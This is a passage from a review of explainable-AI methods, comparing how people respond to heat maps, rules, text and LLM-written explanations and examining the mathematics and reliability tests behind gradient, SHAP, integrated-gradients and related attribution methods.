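In the experiment in *Grad-CAM* (2016), people tried to name the class shown in a visualisation. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. The paper credits the gain to Grad-CAM, but Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and the experiment didn't test Grad-CAM's plain heat map. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution also raised the score, from 53.33% to 61.23%. Guided backpropagation scored lowest, although the paper calls its images more aesthetically pleasing than those from deconvolution.

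All these methods produce pictures, so nobody could have predicted the gap between them from the label "visual". The task was also limited, because someone who can tell that a picture was made for "cat" doesn't necessarily know what the network would do with another photograph. A second test came closer to judging a model. People compared visualisations from VGG-16 and AlexNet, of which VGG-16 is known to be the more reliable network. A shorter paper with the same main title, *Grad-CAM* (2016), reports average ratings in favour of VGG-16 of +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation.

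In a harder test, described in *HIVE* (2021), participants saw heat maps for four possible classes and struggled to work out which one the model had predicted. For one of the methods, BagNet, the maps for different classes looked much the same to them.

Other experiments only collected votes. For *Grad-CAM++* (2017), people compared two maps for each of 250 images and chose the one that better described the object. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08, with the remaining 84.23 going to "same". The paper takes this as evidence of greater trust in the model, but people could judge how well a map fitted the object without knowing anything about the model, and a map that fits well can still be wrong about the model. Crowd workers' answers in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) suggest that Grad-CAM's maps look more focused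 on the object than HiResCAM's, although the paper argues that Grad-CAM misrepresents the network's computations.

### Rules with the same logic and a different layout

Experiments on rule sets tested whether people could use an explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) and its successor, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), used rules about fictional aliens and varied three properties:

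- the size of the rule set, meaning the number of lines and the number of terms in each conclusion
- the number of "cognitive chunks", which are combinations of conditions that act as a single idea
- how often the same conditions recurred

A chunk can have a name or remain implicit. In one of the rule sets, an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy". The other rules in this example are invented:

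```
With a named chunk:
  checking the news ∨ coughing  →  windy
  windy ∧ hungry  →  dairy
  windy ∧ calm    →  vegetables

With an implicit chunk:
  (checking the news ∨ coughing) ∧ hungry  →  dairy
  (checking the news ∨ coughing) ∧ calm    →  vegetables
```

Both versions give the same recommendations. The name shortens every rule that uses it, but it also adds a line and a new idea to remember. The researchers expected these additional chunks to slow people down.

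*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) summarises the finding that size, repeated terms and other kinds of complexity can affect how quickly, accurately and confidently people answer. It also describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which people interpreted sets of separate "if … then" rules more accurately and efficiently than lists of the form "if … then … else". In such a list, a rule applies only if no earlier rule did, so the reader has to check the earlier ones as well. A hospital that asks for "rules" could therefore get anything from three separate rules to a long list in which each rule depends on the ones before it.

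### Text and heat maps in the clinic

Kayser and colleagues compared text with heat maps in a simulated clinical setting. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays. An AI system suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The researchers selected the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct.

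Every participant worked through 20 cases in each of four conditions, in random order: the suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a short text, and with both. They were told that each condition used a different AI system, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The top 20% of participants earned double pay.

Grad-CAM produced the heat maps. A language component trained on radiologists' reports generated the text from the image features and the predicted finding. Three experienced radiologists decided whether each suggestion was correct and rated, from 1 to 7, how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. This rating doesn't measure faithfulness, since a text can describe an X-ray accurately without reporting what the classifier relied on.

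Participants preferred text, which had an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, ahead of the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heat maps (3.11). Participants also estimated that the system with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Despite this preference, diagnostic accuracy over all cases didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Accepting advice that one should have rejected is called overreliance, and an overall average can hide it. A loss of 7.3 points on the 30% of cases with wrong advice lowers total accuracy by 2.2 points, which a gain of just over 3 points on the other 70% would cancel.

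The effect of an explanation also depended on whether its correctness matched that of the advice. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a less correct and a more correct half, which gives four situations:

| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Less correct explanation** | *revealing*: clinicians can spot the error | *confusing*: clinicians may doubt good advice |
| **More correct explanation** | *misleading*: clinicians may accept bad advice | *convincing*: clinicians have good reason to agree |

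An explanation for wrong advice can still be correct in this sense if it points to real signs on the X-ray that would be relevant to the suggested finding. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs). The radiologists had rated the explanations highly, and these explanations led participants to agree with the AI. In another case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis (a collapse of lung tissue), and the poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake.

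In the revealing and convincing situations taken together, accuracy was highest with both text and a heat map. It was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 4.5 points higher than with heat maps alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. In the other two situations, heat maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. The combination reduced it by 3.9 points, which was just short of statistically significant.

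Text did the most harm in the misleading situation, where participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. In the confusing situation, text did 6.6 points better than heat maps and 5.7 points better than the combination. Participants generally agreed with the AI more often when they saw text alone (67.3% of cases) than when they saw other types of explanation (63.8% on average), which fits both results.

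Some of these differences were no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the combination kept its advantage in the revealing and convincing situations. Participants also took longer when shown both explanations, averaging 43.1 seconds per case, compared with 36.0 seconds when shown neither.

These results don't show that words by themselves cause overreliance, because the text could include the size, severity and certainty of a finding, while a heat map could only show where to look. The reports' confident style may also have made the text persuasive, in which case more cautious sentences might be less persuasive.

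### Changing the display and keeping the information

Experiments that give people the same information in different forms are better at isolating the effect of the display. Chakraborty and colleagues asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker with six settings, such as altitude and the egg's starting temperature. An optimisation program recommended values that usually needed some correction. Participants had five attempts at each soft-boiled egg and received feedback such as "slightly overcooked".

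Each person first cooked three eggs with only the recommended values. For the next three, they also had an explanation of which settings to adjust. One group of 71 people saw it as a bar chart, another 71 as rules, and another 71 as sentences GPT-4 wrote from a fixed template. Across the three groups, the success rate rose from 29% (185 of 639 eggs) to 54% (344 of 639).

The format made no significant difference to the success rate (p = 0.47) or the number of attempts (p = 0.89). The groups also rated their understanding of the recommendations similarly. Since the eggs without an explanation always came first, practice may account for some of the overall improvement, but it can't bias the comparison between formats because the order was the same in every group. The rules and sentences contained the same ranges of values, while the lengths of the bars also showed how much each setting mattered,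 so comparing rules with sentences best isolates the effect of format.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) found that the form of an explanation affected understanding, but only for some readers. The study used a method called Occlusion-1 to explain the predictions of QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Occlusion-1 resets one entry at a time to a healthy baseline and records the change in risk, much like the deletion procedure for the flu list. Participants saw the results as a chart or as sentences.

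On a scale from 0 to 10, members of the public rated their understanding about one point higher with sentences than with the chart (p = 0.030). Medical students showed no such difference (p = 0.841), and neither group trusted one format significantly more than the other.

The same experiment shows how a display can distort a comparison between calculations. Both groups said they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP, which appeared only as a chart. When Rago and colleagues analysed the Occlusion-1 formats separately, only the sentences had a significant advantage over the SHAP chart. A developer who saw only the combined result might have credited Occlusion-1's simpler calculation with a benefit that came from the text.

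Rago and colleagues also tested whether people knew what the percentages meant. For one patient with a predicted risk of 31.9%, the explanation listed difficulty swallowing as increasing the risk by 30.8% and being 65 as increasing it by 28.7%. The six listed effects add up to about 108%, so they can't be shares of the risk. Each is the change from resetting that entry alone. Participants had to pick the right definition from four, one of which wrongly described the percentages as portions of the risk.

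For Occlusion-1, the reported odds correspond to about 24% correct answers from the public and 39% from the students, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet both groups rated their understanding above 5 out of 10. Most participants could name the most important factor in at least three of four explanations, but they often didn't know what the numbers meant. The analysis of this test combined charts and sentences, so it can't show whether either format helped.

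A different medium can also make an explanation more noticeable. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people played a fast-paced game with an AI partner that explained its actions in text or speech. Average scores were close: 112.86 with text and 116.00 with speech (p = 0.745). Several people in the text group didn't notice the explanations until later sessions, while everyone in the speech group heard them. The comparison included only about two dozen players, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on performance.

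### Stories written by language models

Language models can turn a list of importance values into a fluent story. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), over 90% of a general audience found stories based on SHAP values convincing. In a credit-scoring test, readers also answered more comprehension questions correctly with the stories than with the SHAP values alone, which is better evidence of understanding than finding a story convincing. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that the stories didn't change whether readers' own decisions agreed with the AI's.

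In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which covers more formats, adding generated text raised people's perceived understanding of every type of chart tested, including heat maps, LIME bar charts and partial dependence plots. The gain was largest for the image example and smallest for the text example, but the experiment had only one of each, and the difference between kinds of data wasn't significant.

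Such gains are hard to attribute to the display alone. *How good is my story?* (2024) points out that a language model may add assumptions that nobody can check against the SHAP values. For example, if a story says that a loan applicant's short employment history suggests an unstable income, the SHAP values may support the importance of employment history but not the reason given for it. The reader then has extra information, which may be false.

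*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations didn't improve judges' accuracy in any of five tasks. A model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and in one task judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They were correct 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's error statistics, and 39.2% of the time when they also had a written explanation, which is not a significant difference. In another task, the explanations made judges less likely to flag unreliable predictions for unusual inputs.

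The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same language models that wrote the explanations, so the results may not apply to people. Lukassen and colleagues also report that written explanations inflate confidence, and that the presence of text matters more than its content. In the forecasting task, though, adding the explanation to the other information did not significantly raise confidence.

### Different readers and different tasks

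The same kind of chart can be clear to one profession and confusing to another. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts considered whether explanations would help customers contest a decision. Several found the SHAP plots confusing, and one suggested that plain text would be easier for an average consumer. Cardiovascular clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised the bars and colours of SHAP charts for giving a quick overview. Some of them didn't understand the axes at first, and one admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was, but a brief explanation cleared this up. The two groups also judged the charts for different purposes, so profession may not be the only reason they reacted differently.

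*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) found that how helpful readers found highlighted words in medical articles depended on both the highlighting style and the type of article. Even the best combinations scored only about 3 out of 5, while the model's predicted probability scored above 4 for every type of article.

Clinicians often favour explanations in clinical terms. The experts in *CHiRPE* (2026) rated charts of symptoms with a written summary highest, above standard SHAP charts of individual words. Grouping words into symptoms changes the content as well as the display, and either change could explain the ratings. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP or with the result alone, but greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right.

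Readers may also fail to notice when an explanation is wrong. *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (Rahimi and Jain, 2022) kept the display the same and changed how the highlighted words were chosen. Rahimi and Jain showed 56 people ten reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative, each with five words highlighted. In half of the reviews, these were the most influential words according to the gradient. In the other half, they were chosen at random from the remaining words. On average, people accepted 4.02 of the five genuine explanations but rejected only 2.41 of the five random ones. The survey was small, and the model's classifications were probably correct, which may have made any highlighting seem reasonable.

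A hospital can therefore use the output format to make a first guess about which explanations its staff will like, notice and find clear. It can't use the format alone to predict whether staff will make better decisions, because that also depends on their training, the task and whether the explanation is correct. A trial with its own staff would have to include cases in which the AI is wrong and report them separately, since Kayser and colleagues found no difference between text and heat maps when they averaged over all cases.

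## Does the mathematical form predict whether an explanation is correct?

User studies can show whether people understand an explanation, but not whether it is faithful, meaning correct about what the model's output depended on. The formula behind the explanation might be a better guide to faithfulness, because it determines what the method calculates.

### One function, five methods

Take a model with two inputs:

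```
f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ + x₁
```

A user wants to explain the output at (3, 1), which is 3 × 1 + 3 = 6. Some methods also need a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

The partial derivative is x₂ + 1 = 2 for the first feature and x₁ = 3 for the second. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 6 and 3. Removing one feature at a time gives the same values, since setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it from 6 to 3.

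**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The method starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time and records how much each one raises the output. It repeats this for every order and averages the results. If x₁ enters first, it adds 3 and x₂ adds another 3. If x₂ enters first, it adds nothing and x₁ adds 6. The averages are 4.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so the SHAP software usually estimates the values, and it tends to average over many baselines from the training data.

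With b for the baseline and x for the input, the earlier calculation for **integrated gradients** is:

```
value of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from b to x
```

The gradient for x₁ rises from 1 to 2 along this line, so its average is 1.5 and the value for x₁ is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The gradient for x₂ rises from 0 to 3, so its average is also 1.5 and the value for x₂ is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5.

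| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| One-at-a-time removal | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Shapley values | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Drawn as two-cell heat maps, the five rows would look to a reader like the same kind of explanation. But the gradient's map would show x₂ as the more important feature, while the other four would show x₁.

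Every row is correct. A slight increase in x₂ raises the output faster than the same increase in x₁, and removing x₁ lowers the output more than removing x₂. The removal values add up to 9, which is more than the output, because removing either feature also removes the product x₁·x₂, so its 3 units count twice. Shapley values split those 3 units evenly between the two features.

Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always agree. For the function x₁·x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature, while integrated gradients assigns 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. Both methods also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so both methods assign 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that a relevant feature in a neural network can likewise become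 irrelevant under another baseline.

### Methods that share a formula

Several researchers have shown that methods with different origins are versions of one formula. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who developed SHAP, used Shapley values to unify methods that switch features on and off. The explanations have an additive form:

```
g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁·z₁ + φ₂·z₂ + …
```

Each z is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and each φ is the value assigned to that feature. In the example, Shapley values give g = 4.5·z₁ + 1.5·z₂. This matches the model when both features are present and when neither is, but for x₂ alone it gives 1.5 where the model gives 0. LIME fits a weighted sum of the same form. If each removed feature halves a sample's weight, as in the earlier LIME example, the values are 5 and 2. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, is LIME with different sample weights.

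Ian Covert and colleagues found that many perturbation methods work by removing features and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. These methods can differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the changes as one value per feature. In the example, one-at-a-time removal and Shapley values differ only in how they summarise the changes.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring gradient methods into the same framework. They show that eight methods all fit a simple model g to the original model f near an input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what g has to match:

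| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | random noise added | gradients |
| Gradient | noise added, with its size shrinking to zero | gradients |
| C-LIME | random noise added | outputs |
| Integrated gradients | whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | gradients |
| Gradient times input | whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | gradients |
| LIME | features switched off, with LIME's weights | outputs |
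| KernelSHAP | features switched off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | features switched one at a time | outputs |

According to this table, if f is linear and gives a weight of 2 to a feature whose value is 3, the three methods that add noise should return 2, and the other five should return 2 × 3 = 6. Han and colleagues tested this prediction on a linear regression of life expectancy, using World Health Organization data with 20 features. For 100 test cases, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the model's weights. Integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs.

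The methods fell into the same two groups when used to explain a neural network, and these groups did not match the usual division into gradient and perturbation methods. Integrated gradients uses gradients, but its values were more similar to those of LIME and occlusion than to those of the plain gradient.

For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the weights. These methods suit a user who wants to know how fast the output changes. But a doctor who asks how much an entry contributed to this patient's score needs the contribution, 6, rather than the weight, 2.

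They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. An explanation that fits the model well for one set of altered inputs will fit it badly for some other set, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. For example, the model sin(πx) outputs 0 at x = 1 and still outputs 0 when the feature is switched off, so LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion find no effect, even though the gradient at x = 1 is −π.

The theorem also affects how researchers compare methods. One common test alters the features that a method ranks lowest and checks that the output barely changes. When Han and colleagues replaced those features with zero, the five methods that scale or switch off features did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A vendor could make its method look better by testing it with the same kind of alteration that the method uses.

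The framework doesn't cover several popular methods, including Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and DeepLIFT. A radiologist therefore can't use its results to decide whether to trust a Grad-CAM heat map.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the comparison beyond input features. They find that researchers who trace a prediction to training examples or to parts of the model use the same three techniques:

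| Technique | Input features | Training data | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | occlusion | retraining without one example | causal tracing |
| Gradient | integrated gradients | influence functions | attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Causal tracing corrupts a model's activations, restores one of them and measures how much of the original output returns. Attribution patching estimates that effect from gradients, which avoids rerunning the model for each component. Datamodels and COAR use weighted sums of ones and zeros, as LIME does, but the ones and zeros mark which training examples or components are present instead of which features are.

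Methods that share a technique also share its weaknesses. The earlier flu model needed only one of two symptoms, so deleting one changed nothing. Removing one of two duplicate training records likewise changes very little. The computation required differs greatly, though, since removing a feature takes one run of the model and removing a training example means training it again. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that function approximation might unify the other two columns as well. Until someone proves this, the results of Han and colleagues apply only to input features.

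### When the gradient points at noise

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, test methods on a linear model, where they can work out the right answer. They generate each input by adding a signal to a distractor:

```
input = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1)
```

In a simple example, a model should recover a number y from two inputs, y + ε and ε, where ε is noise unrelated to y. The inputs could be readings from two sensors on a patient, one that picks up the heartbeat and electrical interference and another that picks up only the interference. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are (1, −1) and its output is (y + ε) − ε = y.

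If y is 0.5 and ε is 2, the sensors read 2.5 and 2, and the output is 0.5. The explanations are as follows:

| Explanation | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 2.5 | −2 |
| Signal actually present | 0.5 | 0 |

The gradient gives both sensors the same magnitude, although the second carries no signal. If the interference is twice as strong in the first sensor, the model needs the weights (1, −2), so the gradient gives the second sensor the larger magnitude. For a linear model, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation reduce to the gradient, so they have the same problem. LRP reduces to gradient times input.

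Kindermans and colleagues propose PatternNet, which estimates the signal's direction from data instead of reading it from the weights. In the linear case, it divides the covariance between each input and the output by the variance of the output. The second sensor's covariance with y is 0, so the estimated direction is (1, 0). A companion method, PatternAttribution, multiplies this direction by the weights to find each input's contribution.

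Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the older methods give incorrect explanations even for a linear model. Whether they are incorrect depends on what the explanation is for. If someone unplugs the second sensor so that it reads 0, the output jumps from 0.5 to 2.5, so the model does depend on that sensor, and a technician would want to know that. The gradient misleads only a reader who takes it to show where the heartbeat is. PatternNet is meant to show that, and it needs a sample of data because the weights alone don't determine the signal.

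Success on the linear case also doesn't guarantee success on a deep network. Kindermans and colleagues compared ways of estimating the signal in the image classifier VGG-16. They divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the highest-ranked patches with their average colour, one after another. A good ranking should make the classifier's confidence fall quickly. The simple covariance estimate, which solves the two-sensor problem perfectly, did poorly. A version that uses separate directions for active and inactive neurons did best by a large margin. Both are correct for linear models, so the experiment was needed to show which works better on VGG-16.

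### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans and colleagues tested whether explanations change when nothing relevant about the model has changed. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from images with pixel values from 0 to 1. They gave a second network the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks therefore had the same weights, gradients and outputs.

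Suppose the input is a single pixel x. The first network receives 0.5 and computes 2x, while the second receives −0.5 and computes 2x + 2. Both outputs are 1 and both gradients are 2. But gradient times input is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the first network and 2 × (−0.5) = −1 for the second, so a pixel that supported the prediction now seems to oppose it.

The experimental results matched this arithmetic. The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet each gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input and LRP each gave different maps. The integrated gradients maps differed between the networks when the baseline was zero, but not when it was a black image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data.

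The zero baseline is a black image in the first network's encoding and a white image in the second's, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. A user can avoid this particular failure by defining the baseline by what it shows, such as an all-black image, instead of by its numerical value.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to the images instead of a constant. The checkerboard appeared in the heat maps from gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with every baseline they tried. PatternAttribution was unaffected because adding the same pattern to every image doesn't change the covariance. Integrated gradients would also be unaffected if the user added the pattern to the baseline, since the formula uses only the difference between the image and the baseline. But the user would need to know how the data was prepared, and a hospital may not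 know this about a model it has bought.

### Randomising the model

A faithful explanation should change if the model loses everything it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. One version of the test randomises the layers cumulatively until no trained weights remain, and another randomises a single layer and keeps the rest. For a linear model, the gradient consists of the weights, so it necessarily passes.

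Another version of the test trains a second model on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn a real connection between images and classes. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the tests showed that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are independent of both the model's parameters and its training data. People had been best able to name the class from Guided Grad-CAM's pictures, so a picture can be easy to recognise and still reveal little about what the network learned.

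However, guided backpropagation passes the input-shift test. Its maps depend on the weights and not on the pixel encoding, so two networks with the same weights get the same map. Passing one reliability test is therefore weak evidence that a method will pass another.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions whether the methods themselves caused the failures. Its experiments use images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and train one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, so the relevant part of the image is known in advance. On these tasks, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The original result may have arisen partly because a photograph with a single object contains little else to highlight. Whether a method passes therefore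 depends on the images and the task as well as on its formula.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the idea into a statistical test for any method. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" brain regions with a standard analysis. The test applies a method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and scores how well the explanation fits each one:

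```
p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)
```

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The experiments used linear probes. In the first, probes on BERT, a language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random copies of the network. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random copies. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

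The third experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained network's last layers scored clearly higher than the random ones, so here the network had learned something about geography. All three experiments used the same kind of probe, so the probe's formula couldn't have predicted which findings would hold up.

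### When methods disagree

Practitioners often encounter these problems when two explanations of the same prediction disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines disagreement using interviews with data scientists, and finds that leading methods often disagree and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the 2022 study covered six methods and four benchmarks, and the median rank correlations were below 0.5. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods rank the features in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The gradient and Shapley values in the example that opened this section have a rank correlation of −1.

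That example also shows why disagreement need not mean that a method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same settings, including the baseline and the altered inputs. A plain gradient and KernelSHAP calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. But if integrated gradients ranks the features differently on two runs with identical settings, the method itself is unstable. The paper therefore advises checking first that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

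*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement isn't evidence of correctness. Gradient times input and one-at-a-time removal agreed exactly in the example, and both counted the product twice.

### What no formula can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from methods with two properties that developers often advertise. A method is *complete* if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the baseline. It is *linear* if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

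An example with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose two bank models score applicants by income alone, scaled so that the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's is 1. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's score rises to 2 at an income of 0.5, then falls to 1.

| | Score at baseline | Score at applicant's income | SHAP or integrated gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
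| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Completeness forces the value to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. A slightly higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but a reader can't tell from the value which model the bank uses.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any complete and linear method, at any input, if the class of possible models is rich enough. It only has to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks easily produce. The baseline must also lie partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. They treat the user's question as a medical-style test with a sensitivity and a specificity, the shares of "yes" and "no" cases that the user gets right. In the worst case over all the models, the two add up to no more than 1:

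```
sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1
```

Tossing a coin achieves the same result, with 0.5 for each. The plain gradient can reach 1 on both if the question is about a small enough change. It fails for larger changes because the model's slope may change just beyond the point where the user measured it.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether the problem occurs in ordinary models, which a worst-case theorem can't establish. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked the answers by changing the feature and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME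 did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

These results are strong evidence against the common inference that a feature with a score near zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Shapley values near zero were read as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. A zero can also mean that several effects cancel out between the baseline and the input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which only one feature is relevant to the prediction, and that feature's SHAP score is exactly 0.

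SHAP and integrated gradients can give correct values despite the theorem. In the bank example, they correctly attribute the whole difference of 1 from the baseline to income, under either model. The mistake is using that attribution to advise the applicant.

Someone who needs the advice can get it by rerunning the model with different incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed for a harder case, a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in the pixels can change the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs, the user would detect over 90% of the sensitive models without any false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this isn't practical for a whole image.

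*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for explanations of single predictions in general. Users can conclude nothing about the model's decision function from one explanation unless they know that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. This is a problem because people most want explanations for complicated models. According to the paper, such methods in their current form probably could not satisfy the European Union's AI Act.

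Retraining causes a further problem when two features carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a lending model in which income and debt-to-income ratio are closely related. Across 20 training runs that differ only in their random starting point, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and debt-to-income ratio first otherwise. SHAP may be right about each model, since different runs can produce models that rely on different features. But a ranking can't be both faithful to each model and stable across runs unless it is allowed to leave the two features tied.

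Looking inside a model doesn't always show which explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with two internal nodes, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher who looks for the smallest part of the network that reproduces its output will find A alone or B alone, with no reason to prefer either. Searching for a small mechanism is sound, but the researcher would also need to set the nodes individually. With A forced to 0, the network still gives the right output through B, so an explanation that mentions only A is incomplete.

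### What to calculate and what to test

A method's formula predicts a good deal about whether its explanation is correct if the user also knows the baseline and how the method alters the input. Broader labels predict much less. For example, Tjoa and Guan's sensitivity category includes both the gradient and LIME, which rank the two features in the opening example in opposite orders.

| Question about an explanation | How to answer it |
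|---|---|
| Do the values add up to the change from the baseline? | From the formula: yes for exact Shapley values and integrated gradients |
| Do they give the effect of a very small change? | From the formula: yes for the gradient, where it exists |
| Would a new pixel encoding change the map? | From the formula and the rule for setting the baseline |
| Would a change of practical size have the effect that the values suggest? | Make the change and rerun the model |
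| Does the explanation reflect what the model has learned? | Compare it with explanations of randomised copies |
| Would the ranking survive retraining? | Retrain the model with other random starting points |

The last three answers can differ between two models that a hospital explains with the same software. Rerunning the model for a few changes takes little compute, and 20 randomised copies are enough for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Retraining takes much more compute, and a hospital that bought its model usually can't do it, so it would have to ask the vendor for the results.

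## Do the categories still work for language models?

Tjoa and Guan built their scheme mainly on image classifiers, small text models and tables of data. A large language model has a different kind of output, a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 predictions. Each prediction could have its own heat map over all the earlier tokens, which is too much for most people to read. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that addresses this by letting the user select one output token at a time.

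Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads the list and adds its result to it. Many current methods are attempts to describe the contents of that list in words.

### Sparse autoencoders

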